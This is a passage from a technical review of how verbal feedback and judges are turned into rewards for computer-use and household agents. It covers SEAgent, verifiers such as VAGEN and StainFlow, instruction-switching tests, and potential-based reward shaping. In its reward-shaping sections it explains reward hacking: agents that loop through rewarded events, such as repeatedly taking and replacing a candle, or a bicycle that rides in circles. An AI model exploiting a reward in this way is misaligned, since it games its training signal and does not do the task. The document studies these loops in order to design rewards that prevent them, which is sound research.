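where $r_{\text{dist}}$ runs from 0 to 1 and measures closeness: the distance between two clicks, for example, or the similarity of two typed texts. GRPO then compares the eight rewards. This means that the agent earns reward for resembling an action the judge approved, and an equally good click elsewhere on the screen scores lower.

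For negative labels, a separate term in the training objective pushes the agent away from the wrong action. The weight on this term has to be small. In Sun and colleagues' tests on the code editor VS Code, success was 34.8% without the term, 37.7% at a weight of 0.2, and 23.1% at a weight of 0.8. The judge's written correction plays no part in the reward. "Put the second candle in the drawer" would contribute only the number 19.

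### How much the descriptions contributed to SEAgent's gains

Sun and colleagues trained agents on five applications: VS Code, the image editor GIMP, the media player VLC, and the LibreOffice programs Writer and Impress. A language model generated increasingly hard practice tasks, so people didn't have to write any.

| Training | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 11.3% |
| Success-or-failure verdicts, one agent per application | 21.8% |
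| Step labels, one agent per application | 32.2% |
| Step labels, one agent for all five | 30.6% |
| One agent that imitates the five specialists, then trains further with step labels | 34.5% |

Of the 23.2-point rise, the first 10.5 points came with plain verdicts, the next 10.4 with step labels, and the last 2.3 from combining the specialists. This split is rough because the agents with plain verdicts also used a different learning algorithm, taken from the earlier systems DigiRL and WebRL.

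None of these rows isolates the effect of the change descriptions. The same judge, trained with descriptions, supplied the feedback in all of them, and Sun and colleagues didn't train any agent with the version of the judge trained without descriptions. The closest evidence comes from a comparison with a very different judge. On VS Code, an agent trained with GRPO reached 34.8% with the World State Model as judge, but only 11.6%, below its starting point of 13.0%, with an untrained judge of 72 billion parameters. This shows that a competent judge is essential, but most of the judge's measured improvement came without the descriptions. Training on judgements alone raised its precision on professional and office software from 23.5% to 65.0%, and adding descriptions raised it to 69.3%.

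In SEAgent, the model that invents practice tasks also reads the descriptions to learn what the software can do. When Sun and colleagues varied how many it received, success on VS Code was 33.3% with 30 descriptions, 37.7% with 50 or 100, and 34.8% with 200. These percentages fit 23 tasks attempted three times each. If so, the best and worst results differ by three attempts out of 69. The experiment has no run with zero descriptions, so the descriptions' share of the 23 points is unknown. It is probably small if the descriptions help mainly by making the judge more accurate.

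The total rise also depended on a weak starting agent. With a newer version of the same agent, the method added 3 to 5 points on Impress, Writer and GIMP. Sun and colleagues suspect that the newer agent had already trained for that benchmark. On four scientific programs that were new to the agent, the gain was 7 to 11 points.

### Different states behind the same picture

Every judge so far works from pictures, and a picture can leave out facts needed to tell whether the agent followed the instruction. For example, once the agent closes the drawer, the kitchen looks the same whether there are two candles inside or one candle and a bar of soap.

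In *The GUI Is Not the State*, Liu, Jin and colleagues (2026) measured this problem in Android applications with a benchmark of 800 pairs of situations. Within a pair, the screen and the next action are identical, but the action has different results because something not shown on the screen differs: where a file is, what the clipboard holds, the order of a list, or the time left on a timer. They tested three models that predict the next screen, and counted a pair as correct only if the model got both results right.

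| Information the predictor receives | Pairs correct, range over three models |
|---|---|
| Current screen and next action | 0% |
| The same, plus the full history | 5–16% |
| A state worked out from the best of the existing agent-memory methods | 31–37% |
| A state worked out by a model trained for this purpose | 60–77% |
| The true hidden state | 70–89% |

The zero is expected, because a model that always gives the same answer to the same input cannot be right about both halves of a pair. The lower rows are more informative because they show that the models mostly failed to use the history, even though it contained the evidence needed to tell the situations apart.

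In a further test, Liu and colleagues took histories in which an operation succeeded on one object and the user cancelled it on another, then swapped the two objects. The models often reported the same state for the object in question either way, though the swap should have changed the answer. Some errors persisted even when the model's memory listed what had happened to each object.

These percentages are for predictors, so they don't carry over to judges, but the reasoning behind the zero does. If a judge has only a photograph of a closed drawer to go on, and always gives the same verdict on the same evidence, it will be wrong about either the candles or the soap, and training can't fix that without more evidence.

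### A verifier that looks inside

A judge that can act could open the drawer. Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Reward Modeling*, built a verifier called VAGEN that does the equivalent on a computer. It is an agent in its own right, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its model, and it looks for cheap evidence first:

1. It reads the final screenshot and a summary of what the agent did, and gives a verdict if these settle the matter.
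2. If they don't, it picks earlier screenshots to inspect.
3. If it still lacks proof, it investigates the computer itself, by running commands and short programs or by clicking through the software.

The summary omits the agent's stated plans, which might contain false claims. Cui and colleagues had two agents attempt 361 desktop tasks and compared several judges' verdicts with human verdicts. All the judges used the same underlying model.

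| Judge's evidence | Accuracy on Claude Sonnet 4.5's attempts | Accuracy on UI-TARS-1.5's attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Final screenshot | 73.8% | 79.8% |
| Last 15 screenshots | 83.7% | 86.7% |
| Mainly probing the computer (an earlier system, ProRe) | 87.3% | 88.4% |
| Screenshots first, then probing (VAGEN) | 92.9% | 93.4% |

Cui and colleagues tested whether the probing mattered by removing the tools for it. In this test they scored verdicts against the benchmark's automatic scripts, which sometimes fail a correct attempt, so all the figures are lower. Without the tools, accuracy dropped from 83.1% to 78.5% for one agent's attempts and from 85.0% to 79.2% for the other's. VAGEN took longer with the tools, averaging 17.4 steps to check an attempt by the stronger agent, compared with 6.4 without them.

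Training with better verdicts also produced a better agent. UI-TARS-1.5, a 7-billion-parameter agent, trained with GRPO on 6,000 synthetic tasks, making 16 attempts at each. Its success rate on the benchmark rose from 22.4% to 34.3% with VAGEN's verdicts and to 30.5% with ProRe's. VAGEN still returns only success or failure, with a confidence level, so it doesn't identify step 19.

Cui and colleagues argue that verifying is easier than doing, since VAGEN was right 83.1% of the time about tasks that the agent completed 55.9% of the time. That comparison overstates the verifier's advantage, because a judge that always answered "success" would have been right about 55.9% of the time. The claim is still plausible, since opening a drawer to check for two candles takes less work than finding them.

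However, a verifier can change the evidence by examining it, for example by taking out a candle whose location it is supposed to check. When Cui and colleagues ran VAGEN several times on one attempt and took a majority vote, they barred it from actions that would alter key evidence, and accuracy still improved. Checking is harder in physical homes. *Advancing Omnimodal Embodied Agents from Isolated Skills to Everyday Physical Autonomy* (Shi, Huai and colleagues, 2026) describes a household system in which commands to lamps and other connected devices return a code that confirms success. Its robots' movements return no such code, so a vision model has to check camera images at intervals.

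### Following the objects that the instruction names

Acting after the attempt reveals the final state but not when things happened. *StainFlow* (Hao, Hao and colleagues, 2026) instead follows the relevant objects through the whole attempt. A vision-language model first extracts the things in the instruction that a screenshot could show, which for the candle task would be the candles and the drawer. At every step, it then records whether each object is visible, how confident the model is, what state the object is in, and what changed.

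Each object $i$ gets a score $s_{t,i}$ after step $t$, which the paper compares to the concentration of a stain:

$$s_{t,i} = \begin{cases} c_{t,i} & \text{if the object is visible} \\ \gamma_i \, s_{t-1,i} & \text{if it is out of sight} \end{cases}$$

Here $c_{t,i}$ is the model's confidence and $\gamma_i$ sets how fast the score fades. Hao and colleagues set $\gamma_i$ to 0.5 for most objects and 0.8 for lasting ones, such as the application the agent is working in.

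A step with a high or changing score becomes a candidate for real progress. The model then gathers the other steps in which the same objects were prominent and checks whether the candidate established something new about the task. These supporting steps typically span more than 10 steps on desktops and phones, so a judge that reads only the neighbouring screenshots would miss some of them. The reward for a step is 0.4 times the weighted average of the scores, plus 0.6 if the step passed the check.

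The check is necessary because the scores track visibility rather than success. Suppose the agent closes the drawer after step 9, when candle 1 has an illustrative score of 0.95. That score then halves at every step and is below 0.001 by step 19. Candle 2, in plain view on the wrong shelf, scores 0.95. Hao and colleagues' tests show this weakness. Steps in failed attempts earned 0.62 on average when the scores were the only rewards, compared with 0.41 under the full method.

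An 8-billion-parameter agent was trained on AndroidWorld, a benchmark of 116 phone tasks. It completed 48.3% of the tasks before training, 54.3% after training on the simulator's success-or-failure reward alone, and 62.3% when StainFlow's step rewards were added. OS-Themis, an earlier system that checks milestones, reached 60.3% with the same judging model. StainFlow's lead is about two tasks over OS-Themis and about nine over the success-or-failure reward alone.

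When used only to judge whether attempts succeeded, StainFlow was right 88.2% of the time on a benchmark covering phones, computers and websites, compared with 86.6% for OS-Themis. Its component tests don't remove only the written state changes, so their separate contribution is unmeasured, as it is in SEAgent. StainFlow also uses only what is visible on the screen, so it has to guess if, for example, two candles go into an opaque bag and one comes out.

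### Completing a task and following an instruction

Even a perfect record of the final state would show only whether the house ended up as the instruction asked, not whether the agent used the instruction. An agent that always puts candles in drawers would pass a check for candles in a drawer even if the instruction were blank.

To test for following, one has to change the instruction while keeping the scene the same. If $g$ is the original instruction and $g'$ a different one that is also possible in that scene, the relevant quantity is

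$$P(\text{achieves } g' \mid \text{told } g') - P(\text{achieves } g' \mid \text{told } g)$$

Without the subtraction, a judge can credit the agent with following an instruction it ignored. Suppose someone interrupts the illustrative attempt at step 12 with "put a candle on the shelf instead", and the agent carries on exactly as before. It puts candle 2 on the shelf at step 19, as it would have done anyway, and the judge reports success.

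Yardımcı's study of November 2026 switches instructions in this way. It tests vision-language-action policies, which take camera images and an instruction and output a robot's movements. The main policy, GR00T N1.7, controlled a simulated arm in a scene that allows ten different tasks. With one instruction throughout, it succeeded in 81 or 82 of 100 attempts. Yardımcı then replaced the instruction after 40% or 70% of the time the original task usually takes. In control runs, the policy never finished the original task by either point, so there was still time to switch tasks. Yardımcı ran the same test on a second policy, π0.5. Each column covers 1,080 attempts.

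| Outcome | GR00T, switch at 40% | GR00T, switch at 70% | π0.5, switch at 40% | π0.5, switch at 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completed the new task | 60 | 36 | 9 | 9 |
| Completed only the old task | 541 | 786 | 288 | 343 |
| Completed neither | 479 | 258 | 783 | 728 |

GR00T completed the new task in 96 of 2,160 attempts, and in 44 of those it finished the old task first. π0.5 completed the new task in 18 of 2,160 attempts, although it had succeeded in 561 of 630 attempts with a fixed instruction. Both policies would have scored well if judged only on attempts with a fixed instruction.

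They do use language to some extent. GR00T uses the first instruction to choose among the tasks, and when the instruction was switched at 10% of the usual time, it completed the new task and not the original one in 123 of 360 attempts. When the switch came at 25%, it did so in 15 of 360. The policy seems to settle on a task early and then rely on visual input.

Some of the "neither" outcomes, which make up most of π0.5's results, might be due to a lack of skill at starting a new task from an unusual position rather than a failure to respond to the new instruction. But *DeRail* (2026) reports that policies told to "remain still" partway through a task often failed to stop, even after extra training on that instruction, and standing still takes no skill. *Escaping the instruction blackhole of vision-language-action policies via optimal-transport wormholes* (2026) measures how strongly a new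 instruction shifts the robot's movement towards the new task. For π0.5, the measure fell from 0.93 at the start to 0.01 by time step 20. At step 30 of one run with a related policy, the new instruction's key word still received most of its original attention inside the network, but the movements were the same with either instruction.

Imitation learning can produce this habit. Yardımcı notes that each demonstration normally carries a single instruction. Once the arm is moving toward an object, the image already shows what the task is, so reading the instruction no longer helps the policy predict the next movement. Demonstrations that include instruction switches can largely fix this, and Yardımcı cites a rise from about 1% to between 85% and 92% for π0.5.

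Yardımcı proposes a remedy based on reward instead:

$$r_t = r_{\text{task}} + 0.5\, r_{\text{obey}}$$

The first term rewards the robot at the end if it has fulfilled the last instruction, and the second rewards it when it fulfils its current instruction. After the instruction changes, finishing the old task brings no reward. Yardımcı hasn't yet trained a policy with this reward, so its effect is unknown.

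The reward also involves no explanation. It comes from the simulator's test of whether a goal holds, which a real kitchen doesn't have. There, a judge would have to work from images and know which instruction was in force at each moment. Yardımcı tried the robot's own type of vision-language model, with about 2 billion parameters, as the judge. Given two camera images from the end of each attempt, it assigned a successful attempt a higher probability of success than a failed one in 52% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Its written notes described the state of the task correctly for 34 of 60 images at best. Larger judges like Cui and colleagues' are far more accurate on desktops, but they have not yet been tested on a robot whose instructions change halfway through.

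## How are words turned into intermediate rewards?

If an agent is judged only after thirty steps, its reward is still sparse, however accurate the judge is. Reward shaping adds smaller rewards along the way, and descriptions of the attempt are an obvious source for them. For example, if taking a candle is progress, a developer might give the agent a small reward whenever "The agent takes a candle" is true. But the agent then learns to make that sentence true as often as possible.

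### The danger of paying for events

In an illustrative scheme, an agent receives a reward of 1 for finishing the candle task and 0.5 for each step described as "takes a candle". An agent that takes two candles and stores them receives 0.5 + 0.5 + 1 = 2.0, while one that takes a candle and puts it back five times receives 2.5 in ten steps and leaves the drawer empty. A better describer wouldn't prevent this, because every description was already accurate.

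The agent can do better still by taking and replacing candles until it has just enough steps left to finish the task. A judge that looked only at the final state would count that as a success.

Randløv and Alstrøm ran into this problem in 1998 with a simulated bicycle. It earned reward for moving towards its goal and lost nothing for moving away, so it learned to ride in circles.

### Paying for changes in the situation

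Ng, Harada and Russell published the standard remedy in 1999. A function Φ, called a potential, gives each state a number for how promising it looks. The bonus for a step from state $s$ to state $s'$ is

$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

and the agent receives it on top of the task reward. Improving the situation earns a bonus, and undoing the improvement costs as much as it earned.

Suppose each candle the agent is holding or has stored in the drawer adds 0.5 to the potential, and γ is 1. The potential is 0 once the attempt is over.

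| Behaviour | Total when each "takes a candle" pays 0.5 | Total with the potential |
|---|---|---|
| Take a candle | 0.5 | 0.5 − 0 = 0.5 |
| Put it back | 0 | 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 |
| Do both five times | 2.5 | 0 |
| Store both candles and finish | 2.0 | 1.0 |

The agent now gains nothing from the loop. If it finishes the task, its total reward is exactly the task reward, because the last step subtracts the 1.0 it received for the two candles.

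The same cancellation happens in any attempt. Each state's potential comes in when the agent arrives and goes out when it leaves, so over $T$ steps only the two ends remain:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \left(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right) = \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The starting state is the same whatever the agent does, so if the other term vanishes, shaping shifts every policy's total by the same amount and can't change which policy is best. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) corrects a common overstatement of this result by noting that single steps in a loop can still earn a bonus, though no policy can raise its total by looping.

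Bonuses that add up to a constant can still help because they arrive early. Wiewiora showed in 2003 that, for simple learners that keep a table of values, shaping is equivalent to giving the learner Φ as its first guess of how promising each state is. A good first guess reduces the exploration needed, and the learner can correct its errors through experience.

The cancellation is a problem for GRPO, however, because GRPO compares whole attempts. With γ = 1, each attempt's bonuses add up to the same −Φ(s₀). Subtracting the group's average removes them, so the agent would still learn nothing from eight failures. Potential-based shaping helps only algorithms that credit each step separately.

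### What the theorem requires

The guarantee covers only bonuses of this form, added to the original task reward. Ng and colleagues also proved that if a developer knows nothing about how the environment behaves, no other kind of single-step bonus is sure to leave the best policies unchanged, apart from rescaling the reward. For tasks that never end, the potential must be bounded and γ must be below 1, so that the last term shrinks to zero.

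Grześ pointed out in 2017 that when a task ends, as household tasks do, the final potential has to be zero. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains why: each step removes the potential that the previous step added, but no step follows the last one to remove what it added. Suppose a describer overrates holding a candle and gives it a potential of 1.2, while the finished task has a potential of 0. An agent that runs out of time while holding a candle would keep 1.2, which is more than the reward of 1 for finishing. Setting the final potential to zero removes the 1.2.

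The drawback, noted in *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023), is that all attempts that miss the goal then have the same total, whether the agent stored one candle or never entered the kitchen. That paper's method keeps non-zero final potentials, which gives up the guarantee but is meant to speed up learning.

Many useful sentences describe the history of an attempt, such as "The agent has taken a candle for the first time." After the agent puts the candle back, the room looks as it did before, so no potential that depends only on the room can express this sentence. *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) extends the theorem to potentials that take the whole history as input. But "has taken a candle" stays true for the rest of the attempt, so the agent loses no reward by putting the candle back, and only the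 reset at the end cancels the bonus. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) stresses that without the reset, the leftover term depends on the agent's actions and can change the best policy.

Bonuses for particular actions also need care. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) explains that scoring actions with a potential shifts their estimated values by different amounts, so the agent has to undo the shift before choosing an action. According to *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025), a published method for converting bonuses into potentials changes the best policy in some cases, so developers can't assume the conversion is safe.

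### Matching actions to an instruction

This theory doesn't explain how to turn a sentence into a numerical reward. In *Using Natural Language for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Goyal, Niekum and Mooney (2019) computed one from how well the agent's actions fit the instruction. They worked with *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game where the player climbs ladders and jumps over skulls, and where random play rarely makes progress.

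Crowd workers watched 2,708 three-second clips of people playing and wrote what they would tell a friend to do. The researchers discarded the useless answers, which left 6,870 descriptions. Their system, LEARN, reduces a stretch of play to the share of time spent on each of 18 actions. A network was trained on matching and deliberately mismatched pairs to estimate whether a description fits such a list of shares. While the agent trains, the potential used to compute intermediate rewards is the network's probability that the instruction fits the actions so far, minus its probability that it doesn't. For "climb down the ladder", pressing anything but "down" tended to lower the potential.

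Goyal and colleagues tested this on 15 tasks that gave a reward of 1 for reaching a goal. Their main result is that language led to success "60% more often". This compares numbers of successful attempts, not success rates. Over 500,000 steps of training, agents averaged 1,529 successes with language and 903 without, which is actually 69% more. The average also gives most weight to the easy tasks, where agents succeed far more often. Task by task, language sped up learning on 11 of the 15, made no clear difference on three, and slowed it on one, whose instructions used the poorly learned word "jump". By the end of training, the agents with language were better on eight tasks and about equal on seven.

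LEARN's potential depends on all the agent's past actions, and Goyal and colleagues extend the theorem to cover it by treating the action counts as part of the state. In their proof, they don't mention resetting the potential at the end of an attempt.

The larger weakness is that counting actions ignores both their order and their objects. "Put candle 2 on shelf 1" and "put candle 2 in drawer 1" are both "put" commands, so a system that counts commands would rate the mistake at step 19 as highly as the correct action.

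### Questions that the attempt should answer

*EAGER* (Carta, Oudeyer and colleagues, 2022) is based on the idea that a good attempt should contain enough information to reconstruct the instruction. The system creates questions by hiding one word of the instruction at a time. For example, "put two candles in the drawer" could become "put two [blank] in the drawer" and "put two candles in the [blank]". At every step, a second network predicts the missing words from the attempt so far. When it gets one right, the agent receives a bonus proportional to the network's confidence, and the system removes that question from the list.

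The candle loop would therefore earn its bonus only once. Objects also matter, because a candle on the shelf doesn't support the answer "drawer". *EAGER* hides only nouns and adjectives, so for the candle task it would need an extra rule to generate questions about "two".

Carta and colleagues trained the answering network on 7,500 successful attempts by a scripted program for each kind of task. They made the program take some random actions so that the network would also recognise the clumsy attempts of an agent early in training. They paired some attempts with questions about other instructions and trained the network to mark those questions as unanswerable. The agent learned more slowly when they removed this option, or when they gave it a fixed bonus regardless of the network's confidence.

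*EAGER* handles the end of an attempt differently from standard shaping. If the agent succeeds, the final reward loses all the bonuses it collected:

$$r'_N = r_N - \sum_{t} \gamma^{\,t-N} b_t$$

where $r_N$ is the task reward at the final step $N$ and $b_t$ is the bonus at step $t$. If the agent fails, it keeps them. To stop failure from becoming attractive, Carta and colleagues limit each bonus so that even a failed attempt with every question answered earns less than the slowest success.

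That limit works for comparing single attempts, but it is less convincing as a guarantee about policies when luck plays a part. Suppose a success earns a reward of 1 and a failure earns at most 0.9. A policy that succeeds 50% of the time and gets nothing when it fails averages 0.5. A policy that succeeds 45% of the time and gets every bonus when it fails averages 0.945, although it is worse at the task.

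The tests took place in BabyAI, a grid of rooms with coloured balls, boxes, keys and doors. Over four runs per setting, *EAGER* learned faster than the same algorithm without shaping. On most tasks it matched or beat ELLA, a language-based method that needs an expert to choose useful sub-goals. The answering network didn't have to be very accurate, since agents learned at similar speeds once it got more than 56% of its test questions right. However, BabyAI's instructions are artificial sentences, and the questions lose information about order. For "open the door after you pick up the key", the agent earns the same bonuses whichever it does first.

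### A list of steps from a person

A person who knows how to do a task can also list the steps. In *A Narration-based Reward Shaping Approach using Grounded Natural Language Commands*, Waytowich, Barton and colleagues (2019) tried this in a small part of the strategy game StarCraft II, where the agent has to produce as many marines (soldiers) as possible. To do so, it must build workers, gather resources, and build supply depots and barracks, but the game gives no reward until the first marine appears.

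The agent works through an ordered list of commands such as "Build a supply depot". A network trained on 150,000 pairs of game states and commands maps both into the same vector space, so that a state lies close to the command it fulfils. When the game state is close enough to the current command, the agent gets a bonus and moves on to the next one. For the candle task, the list might be "take a candle", "put it in the drawer", "take the other candle", "put it in the drawer". The agent can earn the bonus for each entry only once, and the list preserves the order of the steps, which LEARN and *EAGER* lose.

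Agents trained with the commands ended up making over 30 marines per game, compared with about 5 for agents trained without shaping. Waytowich and colleagues also trained agents with hand-written detectors that gave a bonus for the same sub-goals. These agents learned faster at first, but the agents trained with commands overtook them after about 70 million of the 90 million training steps.

Most of the gain over the unshaped agents came from having sub-goals at all, since the hand-written detectors produced nearly the same improvement. Those detectors had also labelled the data for the language network. Using language added some flexibility in how commands could be worded. Agents still reached 25 to 30 marines when the researchers rephrased the commands in ways the network had never seen. Calling this "narration" is a little generous, because the commands came from a fixed list and nobody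 commented on the game as it unfolded.

### Inferring what a person values

People naturally say things like "good job", "you should have used the drawer" or "I don't like candles on the shelf" rather than listing sub-goals. In *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2021) developed a way to learn from all three kinds of comment. They assume that a person gives each feature of a situation a hidden weight, and that the person's comments reveal these weights.

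A program splits each comment into two parts. One is its sentiment ζ, a positive or negative number. The other is a list $f$ of the features that the sentiment is about, and how the program finds them depends on the kind of comment:

- Praise or criticism ("Not a good move") is about whatever the agent just did.
- A command in hindsight ("Top left would have been better") is about the actions it names.
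- A description ("I think Yellow is bad") is about the features it mentions.

The weights $w$ then follow from a linear regression:

$$\zeta = f \cdot w + \text{noise}$$

An illustrative version of the candle task has two features, candles in the drawer and candles on the shelf. After the attempt that left one in each place, the owner says "not quite right", with a sentiment of −1. Since the attempt involved both features equally, each gets a share of ½. The owner then says "candles belong in the drawer", with a sentiment of +8, which concerns only the drawer. Ignoring the noise, the two comments give

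$$\tfrac{1}{2} w_{\text{drawer}} + \tfrac{1}{2} w_{\text{shelf}} = -1 \qquad\qquad w_{\text{drawer}} = 8$$

and so the shelf has a weight of −10, although the owner never mentioned it. The criticism alone couldn't show which candle was in the wrong place. The regression in the paper starts from the assumption that weights are probably near zero, and with its settings the estimates come out slightly smaller, at 7.7 and −9.0.

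The weights belong to features rather than particular steps, so they still apply in another room with other candles. But giving a reward of 7.7 each time a candle enters the drawer would bring back the old loop, because the agent could take the candle out and put it in again. Using the weights as a potential that scores the state of the room would avoid this. The paper's experiments didn't have this problem because the robot could collect each object only once.

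Those experiments used a game in which a learner has eight seconds to collect coloured shapes without seeing what they are worth. A teacher who can see the values then sends chat messages. In 104 pairs of people, 63% of rounds contained praise or criticism, 34% descriptions and 6% commands in hindsight. Teachers tended to give descriptions at the start and switched to praise as the learner improved.

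Sumers, Ho and colleagues then paired 148 new teachers with three artificial learners:

| Learner | Share of the highest possible score |
|---|---|
| Literal: uses only what the comment states | 34.7% |
| Neural network trained on the human games | 35.0% |
| Pragmatic: also reads between the lines | 42.8% |
| People, from the first experiment | 44.3% |

The pragmatic learner also assumes that a bare mention, such as "pink circles", signals approval, and that features the teacher leaves out are not worth pursuing. With these two assumptions, it performed nearly as well as human learners, who could also see their scores. But the game had only three colours and three shapes, and the programmers could list the likely synonyms by hand. A real kitchen has far more features, and people name them in far more ways.

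### How much words add to a yes or no

A button press is much easier to process than a comment, so comments are only worth the extra processing if they teach the agent more. Suhr and Artzi (2022), in *Continual Learning for Instruction Following from Realtime Feedback*, show how much an agent can learn from button feedback alone. In their game, a person and an agent collect matching cards in a shared 3D world. The person types instructions and can press a positive or negative button at any time while the agent carries them out.

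The training program assigned each press to the action under way 0.2 seconds earlier, to allow for human reaction time. About 63% of actions received feedback directly. The program passed rewards back to earlier actions that had none, which raised the share to 82%. About 7% of the rewards were wrong. After each of eleven rounds, the researchers retrained the agent on all the data collected so far.

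Over 46,573 instructions, the share that the agent carried out correctly rose 15.4 points, from 66.7% to 82.1%. Some of this gain came from people learning how to talk to the agent. To measure that part, Suhr and Artzi randomly gave users either the first or the last agent, without telling them which. The first agent was now right 70.4% of the time and the last one 83.6%, so training accounts for about 13 points.

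In a shorter comparison, the agent learned about as much from button presses as from an equivalent number of games with human demonstrations. Removing the negative-button data lowered fourth-round accuracy from 81.0% to 76.8%.

These gains are large for a signal with no words in it, and they are possible because the timing of a press carries information. A "no" when the agent puts the candle on the shelf identifies step 19 as the mistake, which a single verdict at the end can't do. The "no" still doesn't show that the candle belongs in the drawer, so the agent has to find that out by trying something else.

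None of these experiments had the same people use both buttons and free speech on the same task. The closest evidence is another test by Sumers, Ho and colleagues, in which each learner received only one kind of comment, drawn at random from the human games. Praise and criticism in that test roughly correspond to the buttons.

| Learner | Only praise and criticism | Only descriptions |
|---|---|---|
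| Literal | 38.7% | 40.6% |
| Neural network | 54.3% | 53.2% |
| Pragmatic | 50.4% | 58.2% |

Descriptions gave a clear advantage, about 8 points, only to the learner that could draw conclusions from what the teacher left unsaid. This suggests that the value of descriptions depends heavily on how well the learner interprets language, and current language models do this much better than any of these three programs. The result also fits the teachers' choice to explain when the learner was a beginner who did nearly everything wrong and would learn little from another "no".

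### Language-based shaping in 2026

The 2026 systems use large pretrained models to interpret language, so they don't need thousands of descriptions collected for every game. Only some of them keep the guarantee of the 1999 theorem.

Müller and Kudenko (2026) keep it in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*. A fairly small vision-language model receives a goal in words and two images from the agent's attempts. It writes down what the images have in common and how they differ with respect to the goal, then picks the one closer to the goal. A second network learns a score from these choices, and the score becomes the potential. Müller and Kudenko set the potential to zero at the end of an attempt and cap it at 0.9, below the reward of 1 for success. The cap addresses a flaw in the candle table above, where the potential reaches 1.0 and the step that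 completes the task earns a reward of 1 − 1 = 0.

On seven simulated robot tasks, the model chose correctly 48% to 75% of the time, compared with 49.5% for always picking the same image. Agents trained with the potential still learned faster than those trained with only the sparse reward, though the gain was slight on the two tasks where the model's choices were no better than chance. Adding a score learned from such choices directly to the reward interfered with learning on three of the five main tasks. Wrong choices can slow learning under either method, but only the potential leaves the best policy unchanged.

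In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) use GPT-5 to write the whole reward as a computer program. The model splits the instruction into subtasks and writes several candidate programs, and an agent trains on each one. The model then processes videos of the results, scores every subtask and describes what went wrong, for example that a humanoid robot threw a package it should have pushed gently. It uses these descriptions to rewrite the program, five times in all.

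The main comparison is with Eureka, a 2023 system that revises reward programs using only numbers such as success rates. On four tasks for humanoid robots, both methods succeeded about equally often, but the agents trained with written diagnoses followed the instructions more closely. The numbers Eureka used didn't record that the package had arrived through the air. GPT-4.1 graded how well the agents followed instructions, so it may miss some of the same problems as the closely related model that wrote the rewards.

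The theorem doesn't apply to a program of this kind, because the program replaces the task reward. Bahrpeyma's review also notes that the guarantee covers bonuses added to a task reward, not generated rewards that replace it. The step rewards that SEAgent and StainFlow derive from a judge's reading of screenshots also lack the form of a potential. Developers who use such rewards have to watch the agent and fix the reward when the agent finds a loop.

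They may still have good reason to accept that, because a potential can't change which policies are best and so can't teach a preference that the task reward lacks. Qian, Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language*, want to change which policies are best. Their language model turns written wishes into two rewards. One is for choosing the next subtask and can depend on the subtask before it, and the other is for how the agent carries the subtask out. In their experiments, agents trained this way completed their tasks and followed the written wishes better than agents with a single reward. Suppose the candles' owner wants the agent to store them one at a time and close the drawer gently. The reward for two candles in a drawer covers neither wish, and adding a potential would leave the agent just as free to slam the drawer.

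## Which mistakes in the feedback do the most harm?

A model that turns an attempt into a reward can make two kinds of mistake. It can accept a failed attempt, such as the one that left a candle on the shelf (a false positive), or reject a successful one, such as an attempt that put both candles in the drawer (a false negative). Which does more harm depends on how good the agent already is and what the training program does with rejected attempts.

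### The arithmetic of a weak agent

Suppose the household agent makes 1,000 attempts and succeeds in 100. A judge accepts 90% of the successes and 10% of the failures. It therefore rewards 90 successes and 90 failures, so half of the rewarded attempts are failures, even though the judge is right 90% of the time. If it accepted only 2% of the failures, it would reward 18 of them, and failures would make up about 17% of the rewarded attempts.

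In general, if the agent succeeds with probability $p$, and the judge accepts a share $t$ of successes and a share $f$ of failures, the share of rewarded attempts that failed is

$$\frac{(1-p)f}{pt + (1-p)f}$$

With $t$ fixed at 90%, this gives:

| Agent's success rate | Judge accepts 10% of failures | Judge accepts 2% of failures |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 17% |
| 50% | 10% | 2% |
| 80% | 3% | 0.6% |

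Finding the missed successes would barely help the weak agent. If the judge accepted all 100 successes, failures would still make up 47% of the rewarded attempts.

A judge's precision, the share of the attempts it accepts that really succeeded, depends partly on how often the agent succeeds. *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested a simple judge on OSWorld and on ScienceBoard, a benchmark of scientific desktop software. The judge wrongly accepted similar shares of failures, 27.9% on OSWorld and 24.8% on ScienceBoard, but its precision was 68.2% on OSWorld and only 42.9% on ScienceBoard. The main reason is that the agent succeeded in about 24% of attempts on ScienceBoard, compared with 44% on OSWorld (calculated from the published rates).

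If the agent learns by imitating accepted attempts, a precision of 50% means that half of its demonstrations are wrong. GRPO is more forgiving, because it compares attempts with each other. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes the case in which a judge's errors depend only on whether the attempt succeeded. Subtracting the group's average then cancels the false-positive rate $\rho^+$, and what remains is the correct signal multiplied by

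$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

where $\rho^-$ is the false-negative rate. With both rates at 10%, the signal keeps 80% of its strength and still points the right way. By this measure the two errors do equal harm.

GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the judge's rewards, which upsets that balance. In a large group, the average gap between the advantages of successes and failures is $J$ divided by that standard deviation. Suppose the judge's false positive and false negative rates are both 10%, and the agent succeeds 10% of the time. Cutting the false positive rate to 2% widens the gap by 36%, while cutting the false negative rate to 2% widens it by only 8%. For an agent that succeeds 90% of the time, the two figures swap. So false positives do the most harm while the agent is weak, and false negatives matter more as it improves.

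Small groups add noise. When all eight attempts in a group fail, the agent learns nothing from an accurate judge, but a judge that accepts 10% of failures will accept at least one in 57% of such groups. If it accepts only one, that attempt gets an advantage of +2.65, and training reinforces every step of it. These errors largely cancel out if they are random, like Cideron and colleagues' corrupted labels, but not if the judge repeats the same mistake, such as always accepting candles on the shelf.

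### Agents that did better without language rewards

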